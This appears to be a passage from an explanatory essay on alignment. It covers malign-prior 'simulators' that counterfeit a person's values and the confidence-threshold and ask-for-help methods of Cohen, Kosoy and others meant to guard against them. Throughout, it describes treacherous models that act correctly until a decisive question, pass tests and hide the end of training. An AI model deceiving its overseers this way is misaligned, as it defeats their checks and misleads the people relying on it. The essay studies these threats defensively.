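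Some commenters object that nobody could work out what the simulators want, since any request is as likely as its opposite. Matolcsi replies that all simulators would benefit if we handed power to an AI whose job was to estimate the values of possible simulators and serve them. If so, even simulators with opposite values would partly agree on the answer they want from a pointer. Wyeth accepts Matolcsi's version as a correct generalization of the original, but says that neither rests on reliable calculations. Matolcsi thinks this probably won't matter in the real world in the near future.

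He blames the oracle's mistake partly on a difference in viewpoint, since people have less reason than the oracle to think they are in such a simulation. But he thinks the main error was asking for probabilities without considering how much the decision matters in each case. Suppose the oracle has a 99.9% chance of being in a simulation, and the decision matters a billion times more in the real world. The real world then counts for 0.001 × 1,000,000,000, or a million, while the simulation counts for about one. An agent that weighed decisions this way would act almost entirely as though it were in the real world, and simulators would gain very little by copying it.

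To make this comparison, an AI needs to know the person's values. A pointer is supposed to supply those values, so the AI can't use them to decide which candidate is the real person. Designers could substitute a cruder measure, such as how much matter and energy each decision controls. To overcome a 100-bit lead, the real decision would have to control about 10^30 times as much as the simulated one. Even that might not be enough. Matolcsi allows that simulators with a huge universe could offer the people they simulate large rewards there.

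## Can the AI hold back when hypotheses about the person disagree?

An AI can avoid obeying a counterfeit, even one it considers more probable than the real person, if it also takes less likely hypotheses into account. Under a rule that Kosoy calls a confidence threshold, the AI keeps every hypothesis whose probability exceeds some minimum, and acts only where all of them agree. Suppose the real person has a probability of 1% and a counterfeit has 99%. If the AI follows the most likely hypothesis, it obeys the counterfeit. With a threshold of 0.1%, it keeps both hypotheses, finds that they disagree, and waits for somebody to settle the matter.

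### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm with proofs. Their AI learns to act as a human demonstrator would, and can ask the human to choose the action at any step. It starts with a list of models of the human, each with a prior weight, and then repeats the following procedure:

1. It updates the models' weights using the actions the human has chosen so far, and ranks the models by weight.
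2. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept model gives to the human choosing it.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and it uses the remainder to ask the human.

Suppose models A, B and C have 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of the weight, and α is 1%. The AI keeps A and B. If A gives a 90% chance that the human would approve a plan and B gives 60%, the AI approves with probability 60%, rejects with probability 10%, and asks with probability 30%. If α were 0.01%, the AI would also keep C. If C gave a 100% chance that the human would reject the plan, the AI would never approve it without asking.

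Let w be the prior weight of the true model, |A| the number of possible actions, and θ_t the probability of asking at step t. Cohen and colleagues prove two limits:

P(the AI always keeps the true model) ≥ 1 − α/w

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

If w is one in a thousand and α is one in a million, the AI has at least a 99.9% chance of never dropping the true model. As long as it keeps that model, it can't choose an action that the human would certainly avoid, because the lowest probability that its models give that action is zero.

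The limit on θ_t makes questions rarer over time, though they may never stop. An AI that asked with probability 1/√t at step t would satisfy a limit of this kind and would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps.

The guaranteed bounds are very weak. With two actions and the same w and α, the sum of cubes could be as large as 5 × 10²². Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that are extremely unlikely with the human in charge stay unlikely with the AI in charge. But with these values, the theorem limits an event's probability under the AI to less than 100% only if the human's probability of causing it is under about one in 10^(16 million), even for a single decision.

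The algorithm did much better in a small simulation. A travel agent chose restaurant features for three fussy clients, and the AI had about half a million models of her choices, with α set to 10^(−14). Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the AI asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client ever quit. A client needed a recommendation at about three-eighths of the steps, so the AI asked questions about roughly 4% of the recommendations. None of the models was deceptive, though, so the simulation barely tests how the algorithm handles simulators.

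All these results require the true model to be on the list, so they wouldn't have helped in Ana's case, where the designers had excluded it. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but have no general method for estimating w. They also concede that in many real settings no model on the list will match the human exactly.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee of wise humans, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, though nobody knows which. A cautious AI can rely on the member who predicts the most harm, after allowing for how plausible each member's theory is. This limits the risk only if the correct theory has some prior weight, which the earlier work also requires.

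### The 30-bit requirement

A threshold of one in a billion tolerates a description-length gap of about 30 bits, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. If the counterfeit's description is shorter than the real person's by more than that, the AI discards the hypothesis that describes the real person and sees no disagreement.

| Case | Counterfeit's lead | Real person's share | Does the AI keep the real person? |
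|---|---|---|---|
| Original worked example | 100 bits | 8 × 10^(−31) | No |
| With Levin's time penalty | 34 bits | 6 × 10^(−11) | No |
| Physicalist comparison with a 60-bit influence update | 10 bits | 0.1% | Yes |

With the time penalty, the real person's share falls short of the threshold by a factor of only 17. An imitation learner would need extra margin, because unlucky evidence can temporarily lower the true model's weight. But a pointer's data are fixed, so the real person's final share only has to exceed the threshold.

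The number of counterfeits matters as well as the length of each. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's post presenting the imitation result, imagined ten billion equally weighted models and an α of one in 10,000. The algorithm would keep only 10,000 of them, so it would probably drop the true one, and the others could agree on an action that kills the human. Cohen replied that a small enough α prevents this. In Dai's example, with a trillion simulations each as likely as the real planet, α would have to be below about one in a trillion.

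Kosoy argued that physicalism would make confidence thresholds much easier to use. Christiano answered that thresholds fail once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability. Designers would therefore have to bring the real hypothesis within about 30 bits of its malign rivals, and he doubted that physicalism alone could do this.

In the invented physicalist comparison, the real person starts 50 bits ahead. The influence update would have to exceed 80 bits to push the real person below a threshold of one in a billion, but Xu's highest estimate of it was 40 bits. Those figures favor Kosoy, but they depend on the assumed lengths of the two descriptions of physics.

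### The cost of a lower threshold

A threshold of 2^(−101) would keep the real person even in the original worked example. But each hypothesis above the threshold can stop the AI from acting, and a lower threshold admits many more. In a comment under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy points out that an AI that pauses at every tiny conflict will always pause. If it ignores small conflicts, though, malign hypotheses with an astronomical lead will win.

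For example, a program might predict a person correctly except at decision number k. If the exception adds ten bits to the correct program, plus log₂ k bits to specify k, it adds at most 29 bits for any of the first 500,000 decisions. An AI with a threshold of one in a billion will then keep a program that predicts differently for each of those decisions, and will have to ask about all of them, even if the correct program has nearly all the weight.

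Christiano described a harder case in a comment on Cohen's post. There are N equally likely hypotheses and N decisions. On one decision, a catastrophic action is unacceptable only under the true hypothesis. On each of the others, the right action is unacceptable only under a single false hypothesis, which is different each time. The AI can't tell which of these hypotheses is true, so it must ask about all N decisions.

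Kosoy responded with a rule under which the number of questions the AI asks depends on how much weight malign hypotheses have. The rule covers a human who chooses between two actions and always makes the same choice in the same situation. Designers assume that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have at most ε. The AI discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. It takes an action without asking if support for that action exceeds support for the other by more than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis supports the other. Otherwise it asks the human and eliminates every hypothesis that predicted the wrong answer.

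This takes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. At first, each answer removes about half of the remaining weight, but later an answer might remove only one hypothesis. If the malign hypotheses have a thousand times the true one's weight, the second term is about 1,000 questions. With a 34-bit lead it is 17 billion, which would take about 540 years at one question per second. With a 100-bit lead it is about 10³⁰.

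Cohen pointed out that a single treacherous model is ruled out after one wrong prediction, however much more weight it had than the true model. The number of questions becomes enormous only if many treacherous models make their false predictions at different times. Christiano replied that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the true model, adding unused bits to it should give about 2¹⁰⁰ variants that are also shorter. Cohen doubted that these models would spread out their attempts, because exhausting the human's patience would benefit the other models rather than the one that got caught. Christiano expected competent models to avoid moments when others were likely to trigger a question.

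They also disagreed about whether such a lead is likely. Christiano found a 100-bit gap plausible for models a trillion bits long, while Cohen's best guess was that the true model would be shorter than a treacherous one. Comparing honest bridge rules with simulators raised the same unresolved question about program lengths.

### When there is nobody to ask

These methods assume that a human can answer. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has the AI act on its own in situations similar to those it has already asked about, and ask a mentor otherwise. The AI never observes its rewards, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) recommends that a cautious imitator ask a human demonstrator, if one is available, whenever it doesn't choose an action itself.

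A person can say today whether to approve a plan, but nobody can report what they would conclude after 500 years of reflection. If the real person and a counterfeit disagree about that conclusion, the AI can't rule out either one by asking the person.

Designers could still write caution into the pointer without relying on answers. The AI might take an action only if, under every hypothesis it has kept, the person described would prefer that action to doing nothing. As long as the hypothesis describing the real person stays above the threshold, a counterfeit can't make the AI do anything the real person considers worse than doing nothing.

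However, the counterfeit can block everything else. Suppose the person scores doing nothing at 0.5, a very good plan at 0.9, and a plan that gives simulators most of the universe at 0.51. If the counterfeit rejects the very good plan and approves the simulators' plan, the AI can choose only between that plan and doing nothing. The person gains 0.01 instead of 0.4.

Inaction may also be dangerous, for example if somebody else is about to launch a hostile AI. Kosoy's rule assumes that asking a question can't make a safe situation unsafe, an assumption she says people should question. Christiano worried that many well-behaved systems might all stop to ask at once.

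The AI could also ask the living person to approve its proposed action. This could catch a counterfeit whose plan is obviously bad. But the person may be unable to judge a complicated plan, such as launching a better AI, and their present opinion would replace the long reflection that the pointer was supposed to provide.

### Would a counterfeit pass a test?

Designers could also ask the pointer hypothetical questions whose answers they already know. They might ask for a childhood memory that the person has written down elsewhere, or the solution to a puzzle that the person has solved. The AI would then discard any hypothesis that gives a wrong answer.

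Such tests would work well against accidental errors. If a useless file location has one chance in a thousand of producing each correct answer, ten independent tests reduce its weight by about 100 bits. Tests could also expose a crude imitation that predicts a month of typing but can't follow a long argument. Designers could have the person spend a real year on a difficult question and compare the results with the model's, though success over one year wouldn't prove that the model stays accurate for 500 years.

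Simulators with an accurate copy of the person can pass all these tests by leaving the copy alone. A question too hard for the person doesn't expose the simulators either, because the copy fails it just as the person would.

Like the random checks described earlier, tests can catch a counterfeit that cheats often, but not one that cheats only on the decisive question.

Kosoy and Evan Hubinger disagreed about a similar problem in the comments on Cohen's post. Kosoy proposed training a predictor in many artificial worlds drawn from the same distribution as the real one, so that it couldn't tell when training had ended. Hubinger thought it would be impossible to hide the end of training from any system capable enough to be competitive. Kosoy replied that if the real world came from the same distribution as the artificial ones, the predictor would have no way to tell it apart from them.

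A pointer's decisive question is even harder to disguise. Suppose designers write 1,000 questions that all look equally important, choose one at random for the pointer, and have the person answer the other 999 as tests. A forger who had to choose which answer to falsify before the draw would have a 99.9% chance of picking one of the 999 test questions. But simulators who copy the laboratory also copy the draw and the person's 999 answers, so they know which question is left and can falsify only that answer.
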